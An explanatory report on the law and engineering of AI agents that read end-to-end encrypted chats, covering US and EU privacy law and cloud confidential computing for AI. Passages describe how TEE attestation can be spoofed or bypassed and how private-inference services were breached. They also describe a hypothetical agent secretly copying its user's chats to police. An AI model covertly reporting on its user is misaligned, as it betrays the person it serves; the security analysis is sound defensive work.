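*Chatrie*, decided on 29 June 2026, went further. Police investigating a bank robbery had obtained location data from Google, including two hours of one man's movements. The government argued that he had chosen to turn on Google's location feature and that most users managed without it. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for five justices, replied that almost everything people do on a smartphone requires some kind of opt-in, including sending an email or adding a calendar entry, and that people do not give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone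 users do". A sixth justice, Neil Gorsuch, agreed with the result for different reasons, and three dissented.

It is now settled that police carry out a search when they obtain this kind of location data. The argument that obtaining an agent's transcripts is also a search still rests on analogy. The analogy is good because Kagan compared the location records to emails, documents, photographs and calendars, which users reasonably regard as their own even on Google's servers. A federal appeals court had already held in *United States v. Warshak* (2010) that police need a warrant for the contents of emails. Lawyers on a 2026 panel, reported in Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain*, argued that chats with an AI deserve the same protection, though the firm calls this an open question.

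Some courts have been less protective. Fallon cites *Commonwealth v. Kurtz* (2025), decided before *Chatrie*, in which Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in unprotected Google searches. A prosecutor could also point out that Google pressed people to turn on location tracking without telling them how much it would record, whereas Bob may have deliberately connected an agent to his chats. Kagan's reasoning about opt-ins seems broad enough to answer that argument, but no Supreme Court decision has applied it to an agent.

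Even a clear victory for users would only require police to have a good reason to search. Lawfare doubts that *Chatrie* will restrain them much in practice, because a search is lawful if it is reasonable. The Court left a lower court to decide whether the warrant in that case was valid. In Maine, investigators already had a warrant when they went to OpenAI.

Alice's position is weaker than Bob's. Fourth Amendment rights are personal, as the Supreme Court held in *Rakas v. Illinois* (1978), so a defendant can't exclude evidence just because police violated someone else's privacy. Courts have also generally held that the sender of a letter loses any expectation of privacy in it once it arrives. Encryption had protected Alice in practice, but if police took the transcript from Bob's AI company without a warrant and used it to prosecute her, she might have no constitutional right to object.

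### The Stored Communications Act

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 restricts when a provider may disclose the content of people's communications to the government or private parties. For example, if Bob's wife wants his messages for their divorce, her lawyer normally has to demand them from Bob, because the Act bars his email provider from releasing them in response to her subpoena.

The Act covers services that let people send communications to each other, and services that store or process data for the public. A company that runs a cloud agent could argue that it belongs to the second group. But the protection for that group applies only if the provider is not authorised to access the content for purposes other than storing or processing it.

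In *Snap v. Superior Court* (2024), a California appeals court applied this condition to a criminal defendant's request for material held by Snap and Meta. It held that both companies fall outside the Act's limits on disclosure because they can access and use their customers' information for their own business. The same reasoning could apply to an AI company that trains its models on users' chats. If it does, Bob's wife could send her subpoena directly to the company that runs his agent.

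The case went to the California Supreme Court, where EFF and two other groups asked the judges to overturn the decision. They argue that the law has always protected communications that a provider can access, and that people reasonably expect the provider not to disclose them. Their argument better fits how people use email, which providers have long scanned for spam and viruses. But if the appeals court is right, an AI company that uses messages for its own purposes makes them easier for other people's lawyers to obtain.

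### Chats that OpenAI had to keep

The *New York Times* and other publishers are suing OpenAI for training its models on their articles without permission. They wanted to know how often ChatGPT reproduced their work, and users' chats were the best evidence. In May 2025 the federal court in Manhattan ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs it would otherwise have deleted. Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights* (2025) reports that the court refused to narrow the order days later. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld it on 26 June, according to Rubenfeld and Whitford's *OpenAI must continue retaining ChatGPT conversation logs, US judge affirms* (2025).

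While the order was in force, OpenAI had to keep chat logs even if users deleted them. A summary is an output, so if Bob had asked ChatGPT to summarize Alice's messages, OpenAI would have had to keep the summary after he deleted the chat, even though neither he nor Alice was a party to the lawsuit.

The parties later agreed to end this duty. The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025), filed on 9 October, released OpenAI from it as of 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. It also had to keep preserving the logs of accounts linked to website domains that the publishers had identified.

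The dispute then turned to whether OpenAI had to hand over the chats. The publishers asked for 120 million chat logs, and OpenAI offered 20 million with personal information removed. It later proposed to search that sample and produce only the relevant conversations, but Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that in January 2026 Stein upheld her decision that OpenAI must produce all 20 million. He thought users were protected enough because the sample was smaller, identifying details were removed and a court order restricted who could see the chats.

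According to Pearl Cohen's *OpenAI Must Produce Millions of User Conversation Logs in Discovery*, Stein also considered the privacy interest in the chats weaker than that in secretly recorded phone calls, because users had "voluntarily disclosed" the chats to OpenAI. That reasoning applies to what Bob typed, but not to messages from Alice that an agent had fetched for him, since she disclosed nothing to OpenAI. Her case is closer to that of a person whose call someone else recorded, but the ruling does not address people in her position.

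In July 2026, the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for allegedly deleting chat logs (Law360, *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). In October, OpenAI told the court that its expert had found 24 word-for-word reproductions in the 20 million chats (PayAuthors, *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion*, 2026). By 2 November, the publishers were still waiting for a ruling on whether they could win without a trial (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026).

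### *United States v. Heppner* and legal privilege

Messages that a client sends a lawyer in confidence to get legal advice are privileged, which means that neither the police nor an opponent in court can normally use them. The client can lose this privilege by sharing the advice with an outsider.

In *United States v. Heppner*, Judge Rakoff (2026) held that prosecutors could read documents recording a defendant's conversations with Anthropic's Claude. Bradley Heppner, a businessman charged with defrauding investors of more than $150 million, had used Claude to work out possible defences after he learned that he was a target of the investigation. His lawyers had not asked him to do so. FBI agents later seized about 31 of these documents from his home. Rakoff ruled orally in the federal court in Manhattan on 10 February and gave his reasons a week later, saying that the question appeared to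 be new nationwide.

Rakoff's first reason was that Claude is not a lawyer. He also found that the chats were not confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to collect them, train on them and disclose them to third parties, including government authorities. He thought it was less clear whether Heppner had been seeking legal advice, but noted Claude's disclaimer that it can't give any. Heppner later sent the documents to his lawyers, but that could not make them privileged after the fact.

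A footnote in the opinion matters more for encrypted messages. Heppner's lawyers said he had given Claude information they had told him in confidence. Rakoff answered that even if the information was privileged, Heppner had waived the privilege by sharing it with Claude and Anthropic. If Bob's lawyer advises him over Signal and Bob lets a cloud agent read the chat, a prosecutor could argue that Bob has waived the privilege in the same way.

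Privilege might survive an agent's access for several reasons. Heppner chose to type the information, while an agent may fetch it without Bob noticing, and American courts don't always treat an accidental disclosure as a waiver. If Alice were the client and Bob her lawyer, the privilege would belong to her, and his careless choice of software might not waive it. A model that runs only on Bob's phone discloses nothing to an outsider. These are all arguments by analogy, because *Heppner* did not involve an agent.

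Rakoff's ruling is also the decision of only one trial judge. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) points out that it did not decide what happens if a lawyer tells the client to use AI, if the AI is not open to the public, or if the provider has a stricter privacy policy. Rakoff suggested that Claude might count as a lawyer's assistant if a lawyer had directed its use. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a federal court in Michigan protected material that a person without a lawyer had used ChatGPT to prepare for a lawsuit. That ruling concerned the work-product doctrine, which protects preparation for a trial. Sharing such material with an outsider doesn't automatically end the protection, so the two rulings are easier to reconcile than they first appear.

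### Wiretap laws that require everyone's consent

The federal Wiretap Act lets someone record or intercept a conversation if one participant agrees, unless the purpose is to commit a crime or a similar wrong. Bob is a participant, so his consent is usually enough. About a dozen states, including California, Florida and Washington, generally require everyone in a private conversation to consent. In those states, Alice could argue that Bob's agent needed her permission too.

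She would first have to show that the agent intercepted a message. Federal courts have generally held that interception means capturing a message during transmission. An agent that searches Bob's chat history a week later doesn't fit that definition well. An agent that copies each message as it arrives comes closer, although it too reads the text only after Bob's phone has received and decrypted it. State laws differ, and California's also covers messages that are being received.

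She would also have to show that the company behind the agent was an outsider to the conversation. California judges disagree about when a company that supplies software to one side is that side's tool, like a tape recorder, and when it is an eavesdropper. In *Ambriz v. Google* (2025), people who had phoned businesses such as Verizon sued Google, whose AI had transcribed the calls and suggested answers to the staff. Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court in San Francisco, let the case go ahead. She reasoned that Google could be an outsider if it was capable of using the calls for its own purposes, whether or not it had done so.

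This test would favour Alice if Bob's agent ran on a company's servers and the company could train on the chats, but it would favour the company if the model ran on Bob's phone and sent nothing back. However, the court in *Ambriz* decided only that the callers' claims could proceed, and the case concerned phone calls. The main development of 2026 in this area was Google's agreement in January to pay $68 million to settle claims that its voice assistant had recorded people who had not called on it. Google denied wrongdoing, and the settlement sets no precedent for text messages or agents.

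### False promises of encryption

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act against companies that deceive their customers. In November 2020 the FTC accused Zoom of advertising end-to-end encryption for years while keeping keys that could have given it access to customers' meetings. Zoom settled without paying a fine, and the final order barred it from misrepresenting its security.

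The Zoom case supports the disclosure rule that Knodel and colleagues recommend for encrypted messengers. They warn that companies that depart from their recommendations take legal as well as security risks. The FTC has also raised concerns about companies that quietly change their terms to allow AI training on data they already hold. If WhatsApp quietly changed its terms to allow training on private messages, despite its existing promises, the FTC could plausibly bring a case.

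The law is less useful when the agent and the messenger come from different companies. Signal's statements about its encryption remain true when Muse reads a notification, so Signal has deceived nobody. Meta never promised Signal's users that it would not read their messages. A regulator would need to find a misleading statement by Meta about Muse itself, perhaps on the screens where people choose what to connect. If one company makes both the messenger and the agent, as Apple does with iMessage and Siri, a regulator could compare what it says about each.

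Users can also sue, but courts require fraud claims to be specific. In June 2026, a federal judge in California seemed open to dismissing some privacy claims by WhatsApp users against Meta for this reason, at least for now, according to Law360's *WhatsApp Users Fight Uphill To Keep Calif. Privacy Suit Intact*.

### Alice's rights in the European Union

European law gives Alice more protection because it covers people whose data a company holds, whether or not they are its customers. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), her message is her personal data even on Bob's phone. A company that decides why and how to use it needs its own legal basis, and Bob can't consent on her behalf. The company will usually have to rely on its "legitimate interests", which it must weigh against Alice's.

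Her message about Thursday would make this difficult. The GDPR generally forbids companies from processing a person's health information unless one of a few exceptions applies, such as that person's explicit consent. A clinic visit could count as health data, and so could the nut allergy the agent inferred. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2022 that information counts as sensitive even if it reveals a sensitive fact only indirectly.

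The GDPR probably does not apply to Bob himself, because it exempts what a person does "in the course of a purely personal or household activity", and its introduction mentions correspondence as an example. The Court of Justice reads this exemption narrowly. In *Lindqvist* (2003) it did not cover a woman who published details about her fellow church volunteers online, and in *Ryneš* (2014) it did not cover a home security camera that also filmed the street. Asking an agent to book dinner for two is much more private than either. If Bob used the agent for his business, he would lose the exemption.

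The exemption does not cover the company. According to the GDPR's introduction, the law still applies to businesses that provide the means for household activities. Alice can ask Bob's AI company what data it holds about her and, in many cases, have that data deleted. But she first has to know that the agent exists and which company runs it. The company must normally tell people when it gets their data from someone else, unless doing so would take disproportionate effort. A company that knows her only as "Alice" in Bob's chat may not be able to find her data.

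Article 5 of the ePrivacy Directive forbids anyone other than the users to listen to, store or otherwise intercept communications without the consent of "the users concerned". Since December 2020 this has covered messaging apps as well as phone companies. The plural "users" suggests that both Alice and Bob must consent. But an AI company could argue, as it might in an American wiretap case, that the communication ended once Bob's phone had delivered the message. The article also protects Bob, as the device's owner, by requiring his consent before software reads information stored on it, unless reading it is strictly necessary for a service he has asked for.

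The ePrivacy Regulation that the European Commission proposed in 2017 would have directly addressed whose consent is needed to process a message's content. One user's consent could have been enough for a service that user had requested, while other uses would have required everyone's consent. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it was withdrawing the proposal. How the older ePrivacy Directive applies to an agent on one person's phone is still open to interpretation.

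### Could a government order an agent to report on its user?

The fear that governments will want to question people's agents grew out of the debate about client-side scanning, in which software checks messages or photos on a person's device before encryption or after decryption.

In August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would compare photos with a database of known images of child abuse before uploading them to its cloud. That October, fourteen security experts, including Hal Abelson, Ross Anderson and Whitfield Diffie, criticised the plan in *Bugs in Our Pockets*. They argued that it would search everyone's device without grounds for suspicion, and that a government could later add other material to the database without users having a good way to tell. They also warned that the scanner would add a new weakness to users' phones, and that criminals could learn to evade or attack it. Apple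 delayed the plan and abandoned it in December 2022.

Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, two senior technical officials in British intelligence, replied in 2022 that client-side scanning could work safely in many situations if its designers chose the right safeguards. Apple had planned one such safeguard, under which phones would look only for images listed by child-safety groups in at least two countries. An agent would be much harder to limit this way because it does not need a list. Someone can ask it a question in ordinary language and write a new one in seconds.

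It would also make many mistakes. Suppose a government has agents check 100 million people for a crime that 1,000 of them have committed. If the agents catch 90 percent of the guilty and wrongly report 0.1 percent of everyone else, they will produce 900 correct reports and about 100,000 false ones, so fewer than one report in a hundred will be correct.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a law that could have forced messaging companies, including encrypted ones, to look for child abuse material. In 2023 the European Parliament favored exempting end-to-end encrypted messages. In November 2025 the EU's governments agreed on a text that dropped compulsory scanning and let companies continue to scan voluntarily. Critics fear that the text's requirement to reduce the risk of abuse on a service could still put pressure on encrypted messengers. None of these negotiating positions mentioned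 questioning a personal AI agent.

Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 lets the regulator, Ofcom, order a service to use approved technology to find child abuse material, even in private messages. Before the act passed, ministers said Ofcom would order this only once it was technically feasible. The Investigatory Powers Act of 2016 lets the government secretly order companies to maintain the ability to carry out its warrants. In February 2025 Apple stopped offering British users its strongest encryption for cloud storage after reportedly receiving such an order.

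### Would that require new powers?

The argument that existing law stops governments from ordering agents to inform on their owners is convincing when the order would mean searching everyone. If the U.S. government makes a company carry out a search, American courts treat the company as an arm of the government, and the Fourth Amendment applies. In *Chatrie*, the U.S. Supreme Court objected to giving officials "a virtual panopticon". Federal law requires online companies to report child abuse material that they discover but does not require them to look for it. The EU's Digital Services Act forbids governments to impose a general duty on online intermediaries to monitor what they carry or store. The European Court of Human Rights, whose judgments also bind Britain, ruled in *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024) that a demand to decrypt end-to-end encrypted messages was disproportionate because it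 would weaken security for all users.

The reply is less convincing for an order about one suspect. US wiretap law already lets a judge require a company to help investigators listen to a particular person. In *The Company v. United States* (2003), the FBI had used a car's built-in emergency service to listen to conversations inside the car. A federal appeals court ruled against the FBI, but only because the listening had disabled the service for the driver. An agent, by contrast, could keep booking Bob's dinners while it copied his chats to the police. In 2016 the FBI asked a court to make Apple write software to help unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. The FBI withdrew the request after finding another way in, so no appeals court decided how much new software a judge can require.

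The British government might try to use its existing power to demand technical capabilities from the maker of an agent, but it would still need a warrant to collect anyone's messages. No government is publicly known to have ordered an AI agent to report on its user, so applying these powers to agents is an extrapolation from older technology.

A company that can read its users' chats can report them without a legal order if its terms allow it. In August 2025 OpenAI said that its reviewers may refer a case to the police if a user appears to pose an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* (Christakis and Swire, 2026) uses the phrase "no knowledge, no liability" for the opposite situation, in which the provider cannot read the chats. The phrase refers to Incognito Chat, a mode for talking to Meta AI that Meta announced in May 2026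 and designed so that its staff could not read the conversation.

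## Can cloud processing hide messages from the company that runs it?

OpenAI can refer a chat to the police because its reviewers can read it. Meta, Apple and Google have each built a cloud AI service and say they cannot see what people send to it. If such a service works as claimed, a model on Meta's servers can summarise Alice's messages for Bob without Meta getting a copy.

### Why the text leaves the phone

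A model has to fit in memory to run quickly. Apple's three-billion-parameter model takes up about 1.5 gigabytes when stored at half a byte per parameter, a common form of compression. A model with a trillion parameters would need 500 gigabytes, and even expensive phones have only about 8 to 16 gigabytes for everything they do. The phone must also read the parameters from memory again for each new word it writes, which takes time and drains the battery.

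WhatsApp's summaries didn't need a very large model, at least at first. *Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, 2025), an audit by the security firm NCC Group, reports that the summariser used a version of Llama 3 with eight billion parameters. At half a byte per parameter, the model takes up about four gigabytes. An expensive phone could hold that, but many cheaper ones could not, so in 2025 Meta's servers mainly helped people with cheaper phones. An agent that has to plan an evening across several apps does better with a much larger model, which every phone would need a server to run.

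### Computing on encrypted data

Ideally, the server would work on the messages without decrypting them. Fully homomorphic encryption makes this possible. If the phone encrypts two numbers, *a* and *b*, the server can combine the two ciphertexts into a new one that the phone decrypts to their sum:

$$\mathrm{Dec}\big(\mathrm{Enc}(a)\oplus\mathrm{Enc}(b)\big)=a+b$$

The symbol ⊕ stands for the operation the server performs on the ciphertexts. A similar operation handles multiplication, and a language model's work consists mostly of additions and multiplications. The NYU DeTaIL Lab, the research group behind the Knodel paper, says in its explainer *AI Assistants* that the method keeps messages as confidential as E2EE does because the server never has the key. But the lab calls the method "far from practical" for AI models because it takes so much computation.

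In 2025 a research system called THOR took about ten minutes on one data-centre graphics processor to run BERT, a 2018 model with about 110 million parameters, on a short passage. In early 2026 another system, Cachemir, took just under 100 seconds to produce one token (a word or part of a word) with an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. A 100-word summary has about 130 tokens, so Bob would wait around three and a half hours for it. Without the encryption, the same model would take a few seconds.

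### Trusted execution environments and remote attestation

The companies have chosen to decrypt the text, but only inside hardware that is supposed to prevent them from reading it. An administrator of an ordinary server can read the memory of any program on it. In Meta's system, an AMD processor encrypts a virtual machine's memory with a key that the rest of the server cannot access. The processor also stops the software that manages the server from reading or rearranging that memory. An Nvidia graphics processor runs the model in a similar protected mode.

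Hiding the memory would achieve little if Meta could run any program it liked inside it. According to the ACLU, an American civil liberties group, such a service must meet three conditions at once: nobody can copy the data off the machine, the machine runs exactly the software the user expects, and the user's device can confirm this remotely.

Remote attestation provides the confirmation. When the virtual machine starts, the processor calculates a hash of its software, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software. It then signs a report with a key that it derives from a secret built into the chip. In slightly simplified form, the report is:

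$$R=\mathrm{Sign}_{\text{chip}}\big(H(S),\,H(K),\,n\big)$$

*H(S)* is the fingerprint of the software, and *H(K)* is the fingerprint of *K*, a public key that the virtual machine has just generated. AMD's certificates show that a genuine chip signed the report. The random number *n*, which the phone supplied, shows that the report is new. *K* ties the report to the encrypted connection, so another server can't copy the report and pass it off as its own.

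Attestation lets the phone identify the running software by its fingerprint, but someone still has to examine that software to determine whether it is safe.

### A WhatsApp summary, step by step

Suppose Bob has 40 unread messages in a group chat with Alice and taps the button for a summary. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a white paper that the company last updated in October 2026, and the NCC audit describe what happens next:

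1. WhatsApp on Bob's phone gathers the unread messages in order, with the display names of the people who wrote them. In the version NCC examined, it sent text and, on Android, captions, but no pictures or sound. It left out messages that had already disappeared.
2. The phone obtains an anonymous credential, which proves that it belongs to a WhatsApp user without revealing which one. It disguises a token mathematically, has Meta sign it, and removes the disguise. The signature is still valid, but Meta can't match the token to the phone that requested it.
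3. The phone sends an encrypted connection request through Fastly, an internet infrastructure company. Fastly sees Bob's network address but can't open the request. Meta's gateway checks the token and picks a server without learning the address, so it can't steer Bob to a server that someone has tampered with.
4. The server returns its attestation report. The phone checks AMD's signature, the random number and the chip's security updates. It also checks that Cloudflare, another infrastructure company, has logged the software's fingerprint. If any check fails, the phone sends no messages.
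5. The phone and the TEE agree on a session key that nobody else has. Only now do Alice's messages leave the phone, and Fastly and Meta's gateway pass them along as ciphertext.
6. The TEE decrypts the messages and forwards them, over another attested connection, to the model, which runs in its own TEE. A second model checks whether the summary complies with Meta's standards.
7. The summary goes back to Bob's phone, encrypted. The service has no database and doesn't write the messages to storage, and the model's working memory for the request lasts no longer than the request. If a feature allows follow-up questions, the phone must send the earlier text again each time.

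Meta now uses a weaker form of the third step for some features. These features use the relay to choose a server but then connect to it directly, which may reveal the user's network address to Meta. The messages stay encrypted, but Meta could learn who is using the feature and when.

### The public log of software versions

Cloudflare's log is supposed to stop Meta from secretly running a version of the software that copies messages. Phones won't connect to software whose fingerprint Cloudflare hasn't signed. If Meta has a harmful version signed, its fingerprint is on record and researchers can ask to see the program behind it. Meta has committed to releasing these programs, though it may delay a release, typically for up to 90 days, if the program contains security fixes that other companies haven't announced. Signatures expire, so Meta can't keep using an old version with known flaws.

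Users have to trust Cloudflare to keep the log honestly. Many public logs link their entries in a Merkle tree, a structure that lets outsiders detect whether the keeper has removed or changed an entry. Meta acknowledges that Cloudflare's log is only "a simple log maintained by a third party". Researchers also can't yet compile the published source code and get exactly the program that runs on the servers, so they have to take the finished program apart, which is slower and makes it easier to miss something.

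Meta publishes fingerprints of its models and of the standing instructions it gives them, but not the models and instructions themselves. A fingerprint proves that everyone gets the same instructions without revealing what they are. Bakos Lang and colleagues suggested leaving copies with a third party, who could show what the service had been running if anyone raised a concern.

Bob can use a WhatsApp report to check what his phone sent for processing and which servers handled it, but he has to turn on reporting first.

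### Apple's and Google's systems

Apple announced Private Cloud Compute in June 2024, before Meta's system, and built it on its own chips. Google followed in November 2025 with Private AI Compute, which runs Gemini models on Google's own AI processors. The table shows whom a user has to trust for each part. It is based on the designs Apple and Google published at launch and Meta's October 2026 design.

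| What the user relies on | Meta's Private Processing | Apple's Private Cloud Compute | Google's Private AI Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware that keeps its secrets | AMD and Nvidia | Apple | Google and AMD |
| Physical security of the servers | Meta | Apple | Google |
| Hiding the user's network address | Fastly, at least while the phone finds a server | An outside relay company | An outside relay company |
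| Running only software that outsiders can examine | Meta, and Cloudflare for the log | Apple, which keeps a tamper-evident log and releases its server software | Google |
| An honest program on the phone to do the checking | Meta | Apple | Google |

Apple controls nearly everything in its column, so a user who distrusts Apple has little independent protection beyond researchers who inspect its software. Meta depends on more companies, and a secret attack on one user would generally require one of them to cooperate. But Fastly and Cloudflare have contracts with Meta, not with WhatsApp's users. Bakos Lang and colleagues point out that the ultimate restraint on both companies is the damage to their reputations if someone discovered they had cooperated in an attack.

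NCC Group also reviewed Google's system in 2025 and concluded that Google had robustly limited the risk of exposing people's data, unless Google as a whole organisation decided to expose it. This finding is reassuring about rogue employees and hackers, but much less so about Google itself.

So far, mainly the largest companies have built such systems for consumers. Barczentewicz argues in *Trustworthy privacy for AI* that Apple could open its servers to outside developers without exposing people to much more risk than they already accept when they give an app their data. That would let a small messaging company offer summaries without building a data centre, but it would also make the company more dependent on Apple, which Whittaker objects to.

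### Incognito Chat

On 13 May 2026, Meta announced Incognito Chat, which extended Private Processing from summaries to whole conversations with its assistant. At launch it handled only text. Christakis and Swire call it the most significant structural move in consumer chatbot privacy in two years, because the protection comes from the system's design and not only from a privacy policy. Barczentewicz, in *Meta AI's Incognito Chat*, also welcomes it but calls its transparency "still partial".

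A private conversation with an assistant is easier to reconcile with E2EE than a summary is, because Bob intends the assistant to receive what he writes. The conversation involves Alice only if he pastes in something she wrote or tells the assistant about her.

Web search exposes some of the conversation outside the TEE. When a request requires current information, the model writes a search query based on the conversation and sends it out as plaintext through Meta's ordinary servers to a search company. Meta doesn't attach the user's identity, limits each query to 100 characters and allows at most five per request. Users can see the queries and can turn search off. These limits make large leaks harder, but Alice's whole message about Thursday, including the clinic and the nuts, is 82 characters long and would fit into one query. Leaving out Bob's identity doesn't protect Alice if the query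 contains her name.

### The audits of Private Processing

Meta hired two security firms to examine the summary service before launch and let them publish their reports. Trail of Bits had full access to the source code for its report, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025). NCC Group also worked mainly from the source code and tested some parts in Meta's development environment.

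| | Hess and colleagues | Bakos Lang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | 12 engineer-weeks | 115 person-days |
| Findings | 28: 8 high, 4 medium, 4 low, 12 informational | 21: 3 medium, 14 low, 4 informational |
| Fixed | 16 | 16 |
| Partly fixed | 4 | 0 |
| Not fixed, or accepted as a risk | 8 | 5 |

Some of the flaws would have defeated the whole design. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains that attestation reports did not at first include a random number from the phone. An attacker who broke into one TEE once could have saved its report and keys, then impersonated Meta's protected servers indefinitely. The servers also loaded some settings after the processor had fingerprinted the software, so a malicious insider could have changed how a server behaved without changing its report. NCC found that phones fetched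 some of their encryption settings from Meta, which could have singled out certain users by giving them different settings. Meta fixed all three flaws.

The severity ratings depend on who assigns them. Both firms noticed that phones didn't properly check whether a chip had its latest security updates, but Hess and colleagues rated the problem high severity, while Bakos Lang and colleagues rated it low.

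When the audit ended, two of the eight high-severity problems were only partly fixed, so Trail of Bits was a little generous to write in April 2026 that Meta had patched the vulnerabilities that compromised WhatsApp's privacy model. One of the two was that the server software was hard to rebuild from source. The other was that a phone could verify that it was connected to a genuine AMD chip, but not that the chip was in one of Meta's data centres. Meta now logs which chips it uses, but outsiders can't confirm that nobody has tampered with them.

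Two of the smaller problems also matter for private chats. Meta did not disguise the length of the model's answers, the kind of clue that the Whisper Leak researchers exploited. Someone who recorded the encrypted traffic in 2025 might also decrypt it one day with a quantum computer. Meta said it was working on this problem, and argued that such an attack was unlikely because the traffic is anonymous.

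Overall, Hess and colleagues found no sign that Meta could see people's messages during processing or that the service kept them afterwards. This is strong evidence about the summary service as it stood in early 2025, but weaker evidence about Incognito Chat and web search, which neither firm examined in these audits, and about software that Meta now updates every week.

### What physical access does to a TEE

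University researchers have attacked the hardware itself, which neither firm tried to do. In October 2025 they published three attacks, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, which between them defeated protections in Intel's and AMD's server processors. All three required physical access to the machine, but the equipment cost less than $1,000, even for the attack on the newest memory. TEE.fail also extracted keys that sign attestation reports. With such a key, an attacker can make an unprotected computer look like a protected one.

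Intel and AMD replied that their products were not designed to resist this kind of physical attack and did not promise fixes. They respond differently to software attacks. In January 2026, researchers in Germany described StackWarp, a flaw in AMD processors that a server's operator could exploit without touching the hardware, and AMD issued patches.

The chipmakers' position makes sense for a bank that rents servers from a cloud company, because the bank trusts that company to secure the building and wants protection from hackers and other customers. For WhatsApp's users, the company that secures the building is also the one the TEE is supposed to keep out. Hess and colleagues therefore recommended tamper-evident protection for Meta's servers and records of where each processor had been. Meta says it uses industry-standard physical security but cannot rule out every hardware attack.

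Anonymous routing limits such an attack. Suppose an insider has broken into one server in 10,000 and can't influence which server a phone gets. Each request from Bob has a one in 10,000 chance of reaching that server, so the chance that at least one of 1,000 requests reaches it is about 10 percent. The insider could read some strangers' messages but would have trouble finding Bob's. An insider who also controlled the routing would have a much better chance of finding them, which is why Meta leaves part of the routing to Fastly.

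Larger models add another weak point because they may need several graphics processors, and the fast link between processors isn't encrypted on the generation of Nvidia hardware that Meta describes. The model NCC examined fitted on one processor, but the need for larger models was a main reason to use the cloud. Intercepting the link would take physical access and specialised equipment, and Meta is considering newer hardware that encrypts it.

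### Attacks on smaller services

Attackers have already broken into services that sell private AI based on TEEs. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes two cases from November 2026 in which the attackers got in without defeating the hardware.

The security researcher HD Moore put fake secrets into prompts, sent them to AI providers, and watched for anyone who tried to use them. This led OpenRouter, a company that passes requests on to many providers, to disconnect three of them. One was apparently Phala, which runs models only in TEEs. Phala's breached server was running in a bypass mode meant for developers. Miller writes that the TEE should have stopped the attack if it had been used properly.

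At NEAR AI, another provider, the TEE worked, but an attacker exploited a flaw in the software inside it to run malicious code. Outside reviewers had noticed months earlier that part of this software lacked a password, but they missed the two other weaknesses that made this dangerous. Miller also admits to being among the volunteers who missed a flaw at a third service, Venice, in four reviews of the same code.

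Meta has far more money for security than these companies and paid for professional audits, so their failures don't mean its system will fail too. But they show that published code and valid attestation reports protect people only if competent reviewers keep reading the code. OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was also testing private processing, so reviewers will soon have more of this code to read.

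### Do TEEs resolve the conflict with end-to-end encryption?

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) thinks cloud processing can't hide messages from the company that runs it. In *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) are less concerned about AI that runs entirely on the device. They argue that when a company's server does the processing, a trusted execution environment (TEE) doesn't remove the conflict between AI and secure messaging. EFF's broader position is that AI features must not "decrease the existing security level" of encrypted chats, a standard that even a good substitute for encryption doesn't meet.

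Knodel and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from their strict definition of confidentiality, under which TEEs are insufficient, as Tech Policy Press reports. The formal condition for security from person to person shows why. Let *A* be an outsider who controls the server, *v* everything that outsider obtains, and *h* the probability that they get past the TEE. If the TEE holds, the encryption limits what they learn. If it fails, they may learn everything. Their advantage over someone who knows only the message's length *ℓ* is therefore at most *ε* + *h*:

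$$\Pr[A(v)=f(m)] \le \Pr[A'(\ell)=f(m)] + \varepsilon + h$$

As before, *ε* is negligible, but nobody can calculate *h*. It depends on the chip's design, the software, the data centre's physical security and the honesty of its staff. The 2025 experiments suggest that *h* can be large for an attacker with physical access and the right equipment.

Critics also doubt that users can check the companies' claims. Feisty Duck's *Messaging Encryption Has Come a Long Way but Falls Short*, an issue of a security newsletter, describes Meta's privacy claim for its TEEs as "not something we can reliably verify". The audits published since then weaken this objection, but most people still have to rely on the few experts who have looked. In *AI and Secure Messaging Don't Mix*, the technologist dkg writes that confidential cloud computing has "shaky foundations", especially against a company as powerful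 as Meta. People who really want AI in their chats should run it on their own devices, dkg says.

The companies have a strong case when they compare TEEs with the ordinary cloud. A normal chatbot service may store Bob's chats for 18 months, let reviewers read some of them and hand them over under a court order. Private Processing keeps no transcript for a hacker to steal or a court to demand. To read the messages in secret, someone at Meta would have to defeat the hardware protections, the anonymous routing and the public log without outside researchers noticing, which a merely curious employee could not do.

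Mark Zuckerberg compared Incognito Chat's protection to that of E2EE, under which "no one can read your conversations, even Meta or WhatsApp". Meta's white paper more accurately says that Private Processing is meant to preserve the same level of privacy but relies on different technology with different security guarantees. Meta never has the key under E2EE, whereas Private Processing keeps the key in a machine that Meta owns, so people depend on Meta being unable to extract it.

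For most people who want a summary of a family chat, the remaining risk is probably small. A journalist's source may reasonably refuse to take that risk, but the source has no say in whether the journalist requests a summary of their chat.

### A hostile message inside a perfect TEE

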